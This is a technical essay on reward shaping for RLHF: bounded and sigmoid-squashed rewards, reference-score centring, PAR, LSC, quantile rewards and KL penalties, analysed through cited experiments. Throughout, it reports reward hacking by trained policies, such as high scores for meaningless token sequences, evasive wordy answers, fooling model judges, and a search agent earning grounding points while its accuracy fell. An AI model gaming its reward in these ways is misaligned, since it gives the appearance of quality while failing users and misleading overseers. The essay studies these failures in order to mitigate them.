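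In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a policy to attack an eight-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model received only the answer's token IDs, without the prompt, so meaningless sequences could earn unusually high scores. During training, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail, while a second reward model's scores for the same answers first rose and then fell. The setting is artificial, but it shows that a test on ordinary text can miss a tail that optimisation later reaches.

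### Why each answer needs its own bound

Kwa and colleagues remark that a light-tailed or bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Every reward model technically has a maximum score already, because it can read only finitely many texts of limited length. But the maximum has to be low to offer protection, and a billion would be too high.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality (a standard result about probability distributions) limits how much the average can rise above the reference policy's:

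$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

A divergence of 0.0003 nats, which raised the average unbounded reward by ten points, can raise the average bounded reward by at most 0.012. An upper bound is enough to stop the average from growing without limit, so the LSC transform also prevents catastrophic Goodhart even though it has no lower bound.

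The squashing function must be applied to each answer's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider training that instead maximises the sigmoid of the average reward, $\sigma(\mathbb{E}[U])$, minus a KL penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, every near-optimal policy is then roughly as good as the reference policy.

Suppose a policy's answers all score 0 except one in a thousand, which scores 10,000. The average score is 10, and the sigmoid of that average is 0.99995, almost the maximum. But if the sigmoid is applied to each score before averaging, 999 answers get 0.5 and one gets 1. The average is then 0.5005, so the extreme answer adds almost nothing. PAR also bounds each answer's reward separately, because it applies the sigmoid to each comparison with a reference answer before averaging the results.

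Bounding discards useful information when large rewards are real, as with the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Profits are heavy-tailed, and an agent trained on clipped profits would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Reward ceilings and stronger KL penalties

Fu and colleagues tested the effect of a bound more directly by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for two epochs under several reward ceilings. A ceiling of 5 replaces the proxy reward $r$ with $\min(r, 5)$. In other runs, they left the scores unchanged and varied the KL weight. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and lowering the ceiling had a similar effect.

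They take this as support for bounded rewards. The result does show that limiting the pursuit of high scores helps, but it doesn't show that a bound is the best way to do so, because a stronger KL penalty also worked. It also doesn't show whether a bound helps by stabilizing the critic or by removing the incentive to pursue high scores.

The result also complicates comparisons between raw and shaped rewards. The sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so the same KL weight has at least four times as much effect relative to a shaped reward. Fu and colleagues' default weight of 0.005 therefore restrains a PAR run at least as strongly as a weight of 0.02 would restrain a run on raw scores. Part of PAR's advantage at equal weights may come from this stronger effective penalty. Tuning the KL weight separately for each reward would make the comparison fairer.

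Another weakness of a plain ceiling is that it acts on raw scores, which carry an arbitrary offset for each prompt. If the ceiling is 5 and every answer to some prompt scores above it, all the answers receive the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. On another prompt, no answer may reach 5, so the ceiling has no effect there.

Zhang and colleagues in effect ran the opposite experiment by raising the size of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the scores but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's scores for the policy's answers rose at first, then collapsed as training continued. So two rewards that rank all answers identically can lead to very different training runs.

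Their own remedy leaves the reward unchanged and replaces the KL divergence penalty with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In one version, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to $r - t$ for scores above a threshold $t$, and gives zero probability to answers below it. With a threshold of 3, the factor for an answer that scores 20 is 17 times the factor for one that scores 4, compared with $e^{16}$ times under KL at $\beta = 1$. In these experiments, the stronger reward model's scores usually rose and then levelled off.

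### What an increasing transform leaves in place

Best-of-n selection draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so applying a sigmoid to them would not change which answer is kept, though a hard ceiling could create ties. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, and the method still leads to reward hacking when $n$ is large. They find that best-of-n achieves the best possible win rate if $n$ is well chosen. To remove the dependence on $n$, they penalise answers that the reference policy seldom gives.

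A simulation by Kwa and colleagues shows how large $n$ may need to be before this matters. They drew quality and error independently for up to 65,536 samples and picked the sample with the highest sum of the two. With normal errors, the quality of the chosen sample kept rising as the number of samples grew. With lognormal or moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six cases and then declined. Applying a sigmoid to the sums first would not have changed the picks.

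The size of the reward also affects training, but a hack can succeed within the ordinary range of scores. Suppose the reference answer scores 0, an honest improvement scores 1, and a cheerful, wordy answer that avoids the question scores 3. Their shaped rewards are 0.5, 0.73 and 0.95, so the evasive answer still gets the highest reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly reports that policies focused too much on format when trained with rule-based rewards for maths, and learned to fool language-model judges.

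The KL weight determines how strong the remaining incentive is. With shaped rewards between 0 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.005, the optimal policy can multiply the odds of one answer over another by up to $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. That could turn an answer the reference policy would practically never give into the usual one. The table lists pairs of answers by their centred rewards, with the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer.

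| Centred rewards compared | Raw scores, β = 0.005 | Sigmoid, β = 0.005 | Sigmoid, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | $e^{600}$ | $e^{90.5}$ | 92 |
| 3 and 5 | $e^{400}$ | about 3,500 | 1.5 |
| 5 and 10 | $e^{1000}$ | 3.8 | 1.07 |

Even with a weak penalty, the sigmoid gives the policy little incentive to raise its score from 5 to 10. The incentive to go from 0 to 3 is still enormous, and both real improvements and many hacks lie in that range. Making that incentive modest requires a larger $\beta$ as well as the sigmoid.

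Real runs stop long before they reach these optima, because PPO takes small steps and the policy learns only from answers it samples. A bound therefore mainly affects how fast the policy moves towards a hack. Under a simple policy-gradient update, an answer's advantage sets how quickly its probability grows, and the sigmoid shrinks the gap between centred rewards of 5 and 10 from 5 points to 0.007. Advantage normalisation can undo some of this slowdown, because when a whole batch is saturated, dividing by its standard deviation enlarges the small differences that remain.

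Fu and colleagues describe PAR as delaying reward hacking, and it still occurred in one of their GRPO runs that used PAR. The delay is useful because it gives more time to stop training at a good point, but it does not make unlimited training safe.

There is also a limit that no transform can lift, since the preference data contain only so much information about quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one in a simplified model where the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. If the policy has a KL budget of $K$ and the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons, the gain in true quality is at most

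$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, which includes any transform of the scores. Beyond a budget of about $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference policy brings no more guaranteed benefit and risks reward hacking.

More data raises this limit slowly. If every answer in the data suits the prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 10%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of preferences, the square-root-of-logarithm law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. An important limitation of the derivation is that it ignores how real reward models can apply what they learn from one answer to similar ones.

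### When the reward adds up the wrong things

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a failure that no bound would have fixed. An agent answered questions by searching for information, and rules computed its reward as a weighted sum of five parts. It earned points for correctness, measured by F1 (the overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1), and for grounding, measured by whether the words of its answer appeared in the retrieved passages. It lost points for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

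The agent improved early in training, and around step 500 it gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 the training reward had climbed to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were hitting the length limit and doubled the limit, but the collapse returned at step 1,416.

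Both sources of positive reward were already bounded, but the reward was flawed because the agent could earn points for grounding without being right. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0.5 for grounding, while a partly right one earns 0.6 for correctness and loses 0.2 for extra searches. The wrong answer has the higher total, 0.5 to 0.4, and every increasing transform of the sum preserves that order.

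The fix made the other four parts depend on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\times(\text{grounding} - \text{penalties})$$

The wrong answer now scores 0 and the partly right one about 0.52. Unlike a function of the total alone, the formula can reverse the order because it treats correctness separately from the other parts. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. However, the new reward needs a model that is already right some of the time. If F1 is close to zero on almost every answer, grounding earns nothing and wasted searches are not penalized, so the agent has little to learn from.

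## Choosing the reference score to subtract

Using a squashing function to flatten high scores requires first choosing a reference score that counts as ordinary for a given prompt. Zero is a poor choice because Bradley–Terry training determines each prompt's scores only up to an arbitrary constant.

Suppose two answers to a prompt about soup score 0 and 1, and two answers to a prompt about tax law score 6 and 7. The better answer has a 73% chance of winning on both prompts. Applying a sigmoid to the raw scores gives rewards of 0.5 and 0.73 for soup, a gap of 0.23, but 0.9975 and 0.9991 for tax law, a gap of 0.0016. The same improvement therefore raises the reward about 148 times as much on soup as on tax law, only because the tax scores are 6 points higher. Subtracting a reference score of 0 from the soup scores and 6 from the tax scores before applying the sigmoid gives rewards of 0.5 and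 0.73 on both prompts.

Real reward models have large offsets of this kind. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, the share was between 34% and 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model from the Skywork family scored the same response higher under the white and male versions of a prompt. The difference was larger for responses sampled under those versions, so it was not purely constant and centring would remove only part of it.

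### What centring does by itself

Without a squashing function, subtracting a number $b(x)$ from every score for a prompt does not change the expected policy gradient:

$$\sum_y \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\nabla\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and $b(x)$ drops out. Subtracting $b(x)$ also leaves the optimal policy under a KL penalty unchanged, because $b(x)$ cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Both results hold only if $b(x)$ does not depend on the answer being scored.

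PPO's updates can still change, because the critic has to learn the offsets. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a one-token answer whose advantage is $r(x,y) - V(x)$. If every score for the prompt rises by $\delta(x)$, the advantage stays the same only if the critic's prediction $V(x)$ also rises by $\delta(x)$. Until the critic has learned that shift, two reward models that imply the same preferences produce different updates.

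Centring therefore leaves the critic less to learn, though perhaps not at the start of training. A critic initialised from the reward model probably already encodes the approximate offsets, and with centred rewards it would first have to unlearn them.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the critic and updating on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 preferred their model's answers to those of a PPO model 57% of the time. The two algorithms differ in several other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the offsets.

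Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of their LSC transform separately on a helpfulness task. Centring alone performed about as well as raw scores, as expected from the algebra. The log-sigmoid alone, which is equivalent to using a reference score of zero for every prompt, performed worse.

### Contrastive rewards, the linear case

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, used centring without squashing. Before PPO, they sampled up to five answers per prompt from the SFT model and scored them. During training, they subtracted that prompt's mean score from the score of each new answer. In a test on about 100 helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 and human judges preferred the resulting model's answer 48% of the time and ordinary PPO's answer 29.5% of the time.

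The gain over PPO is surprisingly large for a change that leaves the expected gradient the same. Lower variance and easier value estimation could explain some of it. But the method also multiplies the centred reward by a factor $\lambda$, the running mean of the raw rewards divided by the running mean of the centred ones. If the raw rewards average 4 and the centred ones 0.5, $\lambda$ is 8, and each point of difference between two answers counts eight times as much relative to the KL penalty. This is a much bigger change than centring, so the gain is weak evidence that centring itself helps. The ratio is also unstable at the start of training, when the policy is still close to the SFT model and the centred rewards average close to zero.

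Shen and colleagues also argue that the subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. Their analysis assumes scores of 0 or 1. Let $c_0$ be the chance that a bad answer scores 1 and $c_1$ the chance that a good answer scores 0. The expected centred reward contains the factor $1 - c_0 - c_1$, which shrinks as errors become more common. However, a good answer's raw score averages $1 - c_1$ and a bad one's averages $c_0$, so the gap between them is $1 - c_0 - c_1$ even without the subtraction.

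### What a bad reference does

The level of the reference score matters a great deal when a squashing function follows the subtraction. The table shows how much more reward an answer scoring 5 gets than one scoring 4.

| Reference score | Gap after the sigmoid | Gap after LSC |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (too low) | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 10 (too high) | 0.0042 | 0.996 |

If the reference for a prompt is too low, both transforms saturate while the policy still has plenty to learn. If it is too high, LSC becomes almost a straight line, so training proceeds much as it would on raw scores and loses the protection against extreme ones. The sigmoid, however, is flat at the bottom as well as the top, so a policy trained with PAR would receive almost no signal on that prompt.

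Something similar happens when people rank chatbots by comparing each one with a single fixed opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the opponent on a benchmark of 750 prompts. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of them, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Rankings based on middling opponents agreed best with the ranking from all pairwise comparisons. These results support the reasoning about saturation, but they come from evaluation with coarse verdicts and don't show what happens in training.

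### Which answer to use

The simplest reference score is the score of one answer sampled from the reference policy. This requires one extra generation and one extra pass through the reward model per prompt, and both can happen before training because the reference policy never changes. For Fu and colleagues' first set of experiments, that means roughly 33,000 extra answers, one for each prompt. The drawback is that a single answer may, by chance, be unusually good or bad for its prompt.

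Using ten references per prompt, the default for PAR, would bring the total to 330,000. PAR averages after applying the sigmoid, so its reward differs from the one obtained by subtracting the average reference score. If two references score 0 and 4, an answer scoring 4 gets a reward of 0.74 under PAR, but 0.88 from a sigmoid centred on their mean of 2. PAR's reward rises more gradually when the reference scores are more spread out.

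For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues chose the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores as the reference, to represent a good answer that the model could produce. They sampled 64 answers per prompt, which would come to about 2.1 million for 33,000 prompts. They used the scores to train two small predictors, one for the mean of a prompt's scores and one for the standard deviation, and computed the percentile by assuming a normal distribution. The predictors can then be used to compute references for new prompts without further sampling. If the scores are skewed, the normal assumption gives an inaccurate percentile.

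For harmlessness, the reference replies were variations on "I can't answer that". Canned refusals take almost no effort to produce, and they suit harmlessness because a refusal is usually harmless enough. If they were also used to score helpfulness, nearly any real attempt at a requested soup recipe would score higher than the refusal, and the reward would saturate at once.

When Wang and colleagues added a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward, they chose lower references because a policy pursuing both goals is less likely to saturate either one early. They used the SFT median for both rewards in best-of-n selection, but raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for PPO. The references act as weights, since the reward with the lower reference saturates sooner and training then depends mainly on the other.

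Predicting the average reference score from the prompt takes even less computation. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and fitted a linear model to an embedding of the prompt (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). With one of their reward models, the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in average scores on unseen prompts. This is surprising because nothing in Bradley–Terry training makes the offsets predictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that reward models may drift towards a single scale because they see many prompts with only a few answers each.

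Such a predictor is only a rough substitute for sampling, though. A predictor that explains half of the variance still makes errors 71% as large as those from using one average for all prompts. On maths prompts alone, it explained only 19% to 34% of the variance. It also has to be fitted to the specific reference model, because models differ in how well they handle a given prompt.

Centring discards some useful information about which prompts tend to attract better answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to pick the best 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts, some of which had better answers than others according to human raters. For all six reward models, subtracting each prompt's average reference score lowered the mean rating of the chosen answers, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The size of the loss depended on which model had written the references.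 The discarded information is useful for filtering a dataset but has little use in RLHF, where the policy has no control over which prompts it gets. Someone using one reward model for both could reasonably filter on raw scores and train on centred ones.

### One reference or ten, centred or not

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, varying the number of references from one to ten. The proxy reward and win rate followed similar paths in all runs. An uncentred sigmoid did much worse than PAR with a single reference. In a separate comparison, centred versions of the sigmoid and of tanh (a similar S-shaped curve from −1 to 1) reached higher win rates than the uncentred ones.

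It makes sense that one reference is enough. The references are drawn independently of the policy's answer, so the shaped reward for a given answer has the same expected value with one reference as with ten. Extra references only reduce the noise, and training over thousands of prompts already averages out much of it. The sigmoid also limits the effect of an unlucky draw, since no reference can move the reward by more than 1.

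In Shen and colleagues' linear method, a reference that is five points too high lowers the reward by five points, so using more references should matter more. Their results suggest this. On helpfulness prompts, the margin of wins over losses against PPO was 2.9 percentage points with one reference, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. On harmlessness prompts, the margins were 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7. With about 100 prompts per test, the standard error of the helpfulness margins is about 9 points, so even the rise from one reference to three could be due to chance.

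An uncentred sigmoid can fail because the offsets differ between prompts or because the scores as a whole lie far from zero, and the comparison of centred and uncentred functions does not separate these causes. Subtracting a single constant on every prompt would fix the second problem without extra sampling. A run with such a constant would show how much of PAR's advantage depends on a separate reference for each prompt.

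### Anchors that move with the policy

All the references so far come from a fixed source. As the policy improves, its centred rewards rise, the sigmoid flattens, and the incentive to push further fades. An anchor that follows the policy removes this brake. If the reference were always the policy's own current average, the centred rewards would stay around zero and the sigmoid would stay at its steepest, however far the scores had climbed. (GRPO's group mean is a moving baseline of this sort.)

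Shen and colleagues suggest training in rounds, with the policy from one round supplying the references for the next. This changes only the baseline for their linear reward, but with a sigmoid it would also make the reward more sensitive to further improvement. If a policy's answers typically score four points above the old references, the sigmoid's slope there is 0.018. New references from that policy would bring the typical difference back to about zero, where the slope is 0.25, about 14 times as steep.

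This difference may explain a puzzling result in Fu and colleagues' trial. Two of the methods they compared with PAR use running statistics of the proxy reward:

$$r_{\text{clip}} = \text{clip}(r,\ \mu - s,\ \mu + s), \qquad r_{\text{minmax}} = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the running minimum and maximum. Both methods bound the reward at every step. But after one epoch, the policy trained with clipping lost almost every comparison with the SFT model, while the policy trained with min–max scaling ranked second to PAR on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

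The following explanation is inferred from the formulas, and Fu and colleagues do not test it. Suppose the running mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so that clipped rewards lie between 3 and 5. As the policy learns to write answers that score 5 or more, the mean rises to 6 and the clipping range moves to between 5 and 7. An answer that scores 5 now earns the minimum reward instead of the maximum. The range can keep rising to 20 or beyond, so the reward is bounded at each step but not over the whole run. A mean taken over the whole run would lag behind the policy and slow the rise without stopping it. The critic's target also drifts upward, much as it does with raw scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 avoids both problems, and fixed ceilings did reduce reward hacking in Fu and colleagues' earlier test.

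Prompt offsets are a problem for clipping, as they are for a plain ceiling, because the same window applies to every prompt. If half of the variance in scores is between prompts and the prompt averages are normally distributed, about one prompt in six has an average outside the window.

Min–max scaling is linear at any given moment, so the offsets do little harm. Its range can only widen as new extremes arrive, so each point of proxy reward counts for less over time. With scores between −5 and 15, one point becomes 0.05. At Fu and colleagues' KL weight of 0.005, this is equivalent to training on raw scores with a weight of 0.1, the stronger setting that improved the win rate in their KL test. Min–max scaling may therefore have worked largely as a stronger KL penalty, with the added benefit of a fixed 0-to-1 scale for the critic. But it never saturates, so going from 14 to 15 adds as much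 reward as going from 4 to 5. That fits Fu and colleagues' second training epoch, when the win rate fell with min–max scaling but held up with PAR.

A third method in the trial, which subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation, failed about as badly as clipping. On this account it should fail, because at any moment it only shifts the raw scores and raises or lowers the effective KL weight. In Shen and colleagues' runs, the running standard deviation kept growing, which shrank the rewards so much that learning suffered. They got better results by removing the division.

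Two further runs would test the explanation. One would freeze the clipping window after a short warm-up, which should prevent much of the collapse if the moving window caused it. The other would train on raw scores with the KL weight raised to give the same effective penalty as min–max scaling, and should do nearly as well if that penalty was what helped.

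## Choosing the squashing function

Once a reference score is chosen, each answer has a centred reward $z$. A squashing function turns $z$ into the shaped reward and limits how large that reward can be. The function's slope at each level determines how much one more point of proxy reward adds to the shaped reward. With some functions, the shaped reward also has an interpretation, such as a probability. The table gives the slopes of seven candidates.

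| Function | Range | $z=-5$ | $z=-2$ | $z=0$ | $z=2$ | $z=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling, $\min(z, 3)$ | up to 3, no lower limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, $\sigma(z)$ | 0 to 1 | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.007 |
| $\tanh(z)$ | −1 to 1 | 0.0002 | 0.071 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.0002 |
| Steeper sigmoid, $\sigma(3z)$ | 0 to 1 | ≈ 0 | 0.007 | 0.75 | 0.007 | ≈ 0 |
| Right-shifted sigmoid, $\sigma(3(z-3))$ | 0 to 1 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.0004 | 0.136 | 0.007 |
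| LSC, $\log\sigma(z)$ | up to 0, no lower limit | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| Quantile among reference answers | 0 to 1 | ≈ 0 | 0.054 | 0.40 | 0.054 | ≈ 0 |

The quantile row assumes that the reference scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point.

How a curve's slope varies between levels matters more than its absolute size, because a different KL weight can compensate for a curve that is steeper everywhere but can't change how the slope at one level compares with the slope at another. Between $z = 0$ and $z = 2$, the slope falls by 58% for the sigmoid, 93% for tanh and 99% for $\sigma(3z)$. Tanh is also a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, since $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z) - 1$.

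A hard ceiling keeps the full incentive to improve up to its limit and removes it beyond that, because all answers above the limit get the same reward. LSC behaves like the sigmoid above the reference score and almost like the raw score below it. An answer 20 points below the reference gets practically 0 from the sigmoid but −20 from LSC. This large penalty pushes the policy strongly away from terrible answers, but it also gives the critic large negative targets.

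### PAR as a probability

PAR averages the sigmoid over $M$ reference answers:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

By the Bradley–Terry formula, each term is the probability, under the reward model, that the policy's answer is preferred to that reference answer. Fu and colleagues therefore named the method "Preference as Reward." *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) had already used the phrase for a different algorithm, which learns from stored pairs and needs no reward model. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where one point of proxy reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

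The average PAR over the policy's answers is the reward model's predicted win rate for the policy against the reference policy. It starts at 0.5 because the two policies are the same model at the start of training. An average of 0.8 is a predicted win rate of 80%, whereas an average raw score of 4.2 cannot be interpreted without other scores to compare it with.

The predicted preference always lies between 0 and 1, but it can be wrong, because its accuracy as a probability is limited by the reward model. Fu and colleagues plotted it against the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3, and the two agreed fairly well up to about 0.8. Above that, a higher predicted preference was a poor guide to the judge's verdicts.

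### The link to ΨPO

In 2023, Azar and colleagues had proposed a family of training objectives called ΨPO that covers raw rewards, LSC and PAR. As Jiang and colleagues set it out, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p$ is the true chance that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is a fixed source of opposing answers, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases.

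Let the opposing answers come from the reference policy, and replace $p$ with the reward model's estimate $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds function, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, it undoes the sigmoid and returns the centred reward, so the objective is ordinary RLHF. If $\Psi(q) = \log q$, the reward against a single reference answer is LSC. If $\Psi$ is the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$, the reward for $y$ is

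$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\big]$$

and PAR estimates this average from $M$ samples. The limits of the three rewards follow directly. The log-odds function goes to infinity at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, the logarithm only at the lower end, and the identity at neither.

The version with the identity function is identity preference optimisation (IPO). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO's reward as the expected probability of beating an answer from the reference policy, which is the expression above with the true preference in place of the estimate. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for $y$ by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. PPO with PAR therefore aims at the IPO optimum computed from the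 reward model's preference estimates.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for overfitting in methods that rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If one answer beat another in every recorded comparison, the score gap that best fits the data under that model is infinite, and no KL penalty can offset an infinite reward. With the identity function, which IPO uses, a certain win counts as 1 and an even contest as 0.5, so the penalty can still limit how far the policy moves.

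IPO, however, reaches its optimum by fitting the policy to stored answer pairs with a squared loss, so it needs neither a reward model nor new answers. The loss pulls the log-odds of the preferred answer towards a target $1/(2\beta)$ above their value under the reference policy. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the target is an increase of 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148.

PAR is less general than IPO because it relies on a reward model. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, giving each answer a single score cannot represent their preferences, and PAR inherits whatever ranking the reward model produces. However, the reward model lets PAR grade answers that are not in any dataset.

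### Steeper sigmoids and quantiles

The steeper sigmoid $\sigma(kz)$ is also a preference probability, the one a reward model would give if all its scores were $k$ times as large, so a larger $k$ corresponds to more confident preferences. As $k$ grows without limit, the curve approaches a step function, which gives a reward of 1 if the new answer scores higher than the reference answer and 0 if it scores lower. Averaged over many reference answers, this reward is the fraction of them that the new answer beats, which is its quantile.

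Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, call this quantity the calibrated reward and count a tie as half a win:

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{r(x,y) > r(x,y')\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x,y) = r(x,y')\}\Big]$$

The calibrated reward depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, so any strictly increasing change to them, such as multiplying by ten, leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the scores by ten would turn PAR's sigmoid into something close to a step function. If ties are negligible, the calibrated rewards of the reference policy's own answers are also spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the reward model.

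Ignoring the margins can make the policy train on noise. Suppose the reward model barely distinguishes the reference answers to some prompt, scoring them all between 4.00 and 4.01. The quantile stretches that hundredth of a point over the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas PAR would give all of these answers about 0.5. On a prompt whose reference scores run from 0 to 8, the quantile rises more gradually than the sigmoid, because it keeps rising across the whole spread while the sigmoid rises mostly within two or three points of each reference.

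A quantile also takes more sampling to estimate. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 reference answers per prompt. Under their error bound, the estimate is then within 0.14 of the true quantile for all answers at once, with 95% probability. With a single reference answer, the reward is either 0 or 1.

They trained a PaLM-2 model with PPO on this reward and compared it with the raw reward, with IPO and with two methods that imitate best-of-n selection. At equal KL divergence, the calibrated reward gave higher win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched the best alternatives on Reddit summarisation. A larger reward model, whose choices matched human choices about 77% of the time, judged the outputs.

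Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the quantile for another purpose. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives, for every answer,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = R(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$$

One could fit a policy to this equation by plain regression if $Z(x)$ were known. With raw scores it isn't. It averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's answers, and rare high scores dominate that average. For normally distributed scores and a $\beta$ of 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take around $10^{40}$ samples. Quantiles are uniform, so the average is an easy integral with the same value for every prompt:

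$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

QRPO trains on stored answers without a critic. On one dataset, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 47.7% for DPO. With a Mistral model, QRPO scored about the same as the best alternative. The chosen QRPO models used only one or three reference scores per prompt. More references helped mainly when the training answers came from the reference model.

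Neither paper compares the step with a sigmoid, so the choice depends on how much one trusts the reward model's margins. PAR uses whatever information the margins carry, but the quantile is safer if the scale of the scores is arbitrary or differs a lot between prompts.

### LSC and sampling good answers

Wang and colleagues arrived at LSC by asking what alignment should achieve. Their answer is that the trained model should write what the reference policy would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, that target is

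$$\pi(y\mid x,\ \text{good}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$$

To control how strongly goodness counts, they raise the last factor to the power $1/\beta$. Training on a reward $u$ with KL weight $\beta$ leads to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$, up to normalisation. The two expressions agree if

$$u(x,y) = \log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$$

A preference model can't determine whether an answer is good in isolation, so Wang and colleagues call an answer good if it would beat a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(z)$, and the reward becomes $\log\sigma(z)$.

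When the power $1/\beta$ is a whole number, we can interpret it as the number of comparisons an answer must win in a row to be kept. The answer is drawn from the reference policy and compared with the reference answer, with a fresh judgement each time. It must win once at $\beta = 1$ and 200 times in a row at $\beta = 0.005$.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers, one preferred to the reference with probability 0.99 and the other with 0.999. If the reference is already decent, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. However, the answers' centred rewards are 4.6 and 6.9, which are 2.3 points apart. The table shows how much the optimal policy raises the odds of the better answer relative to the other.

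| KL weight | Raw score | LSC | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 11 billion | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.005 | about $10^{201}$ | 6.1 | 6.0 |

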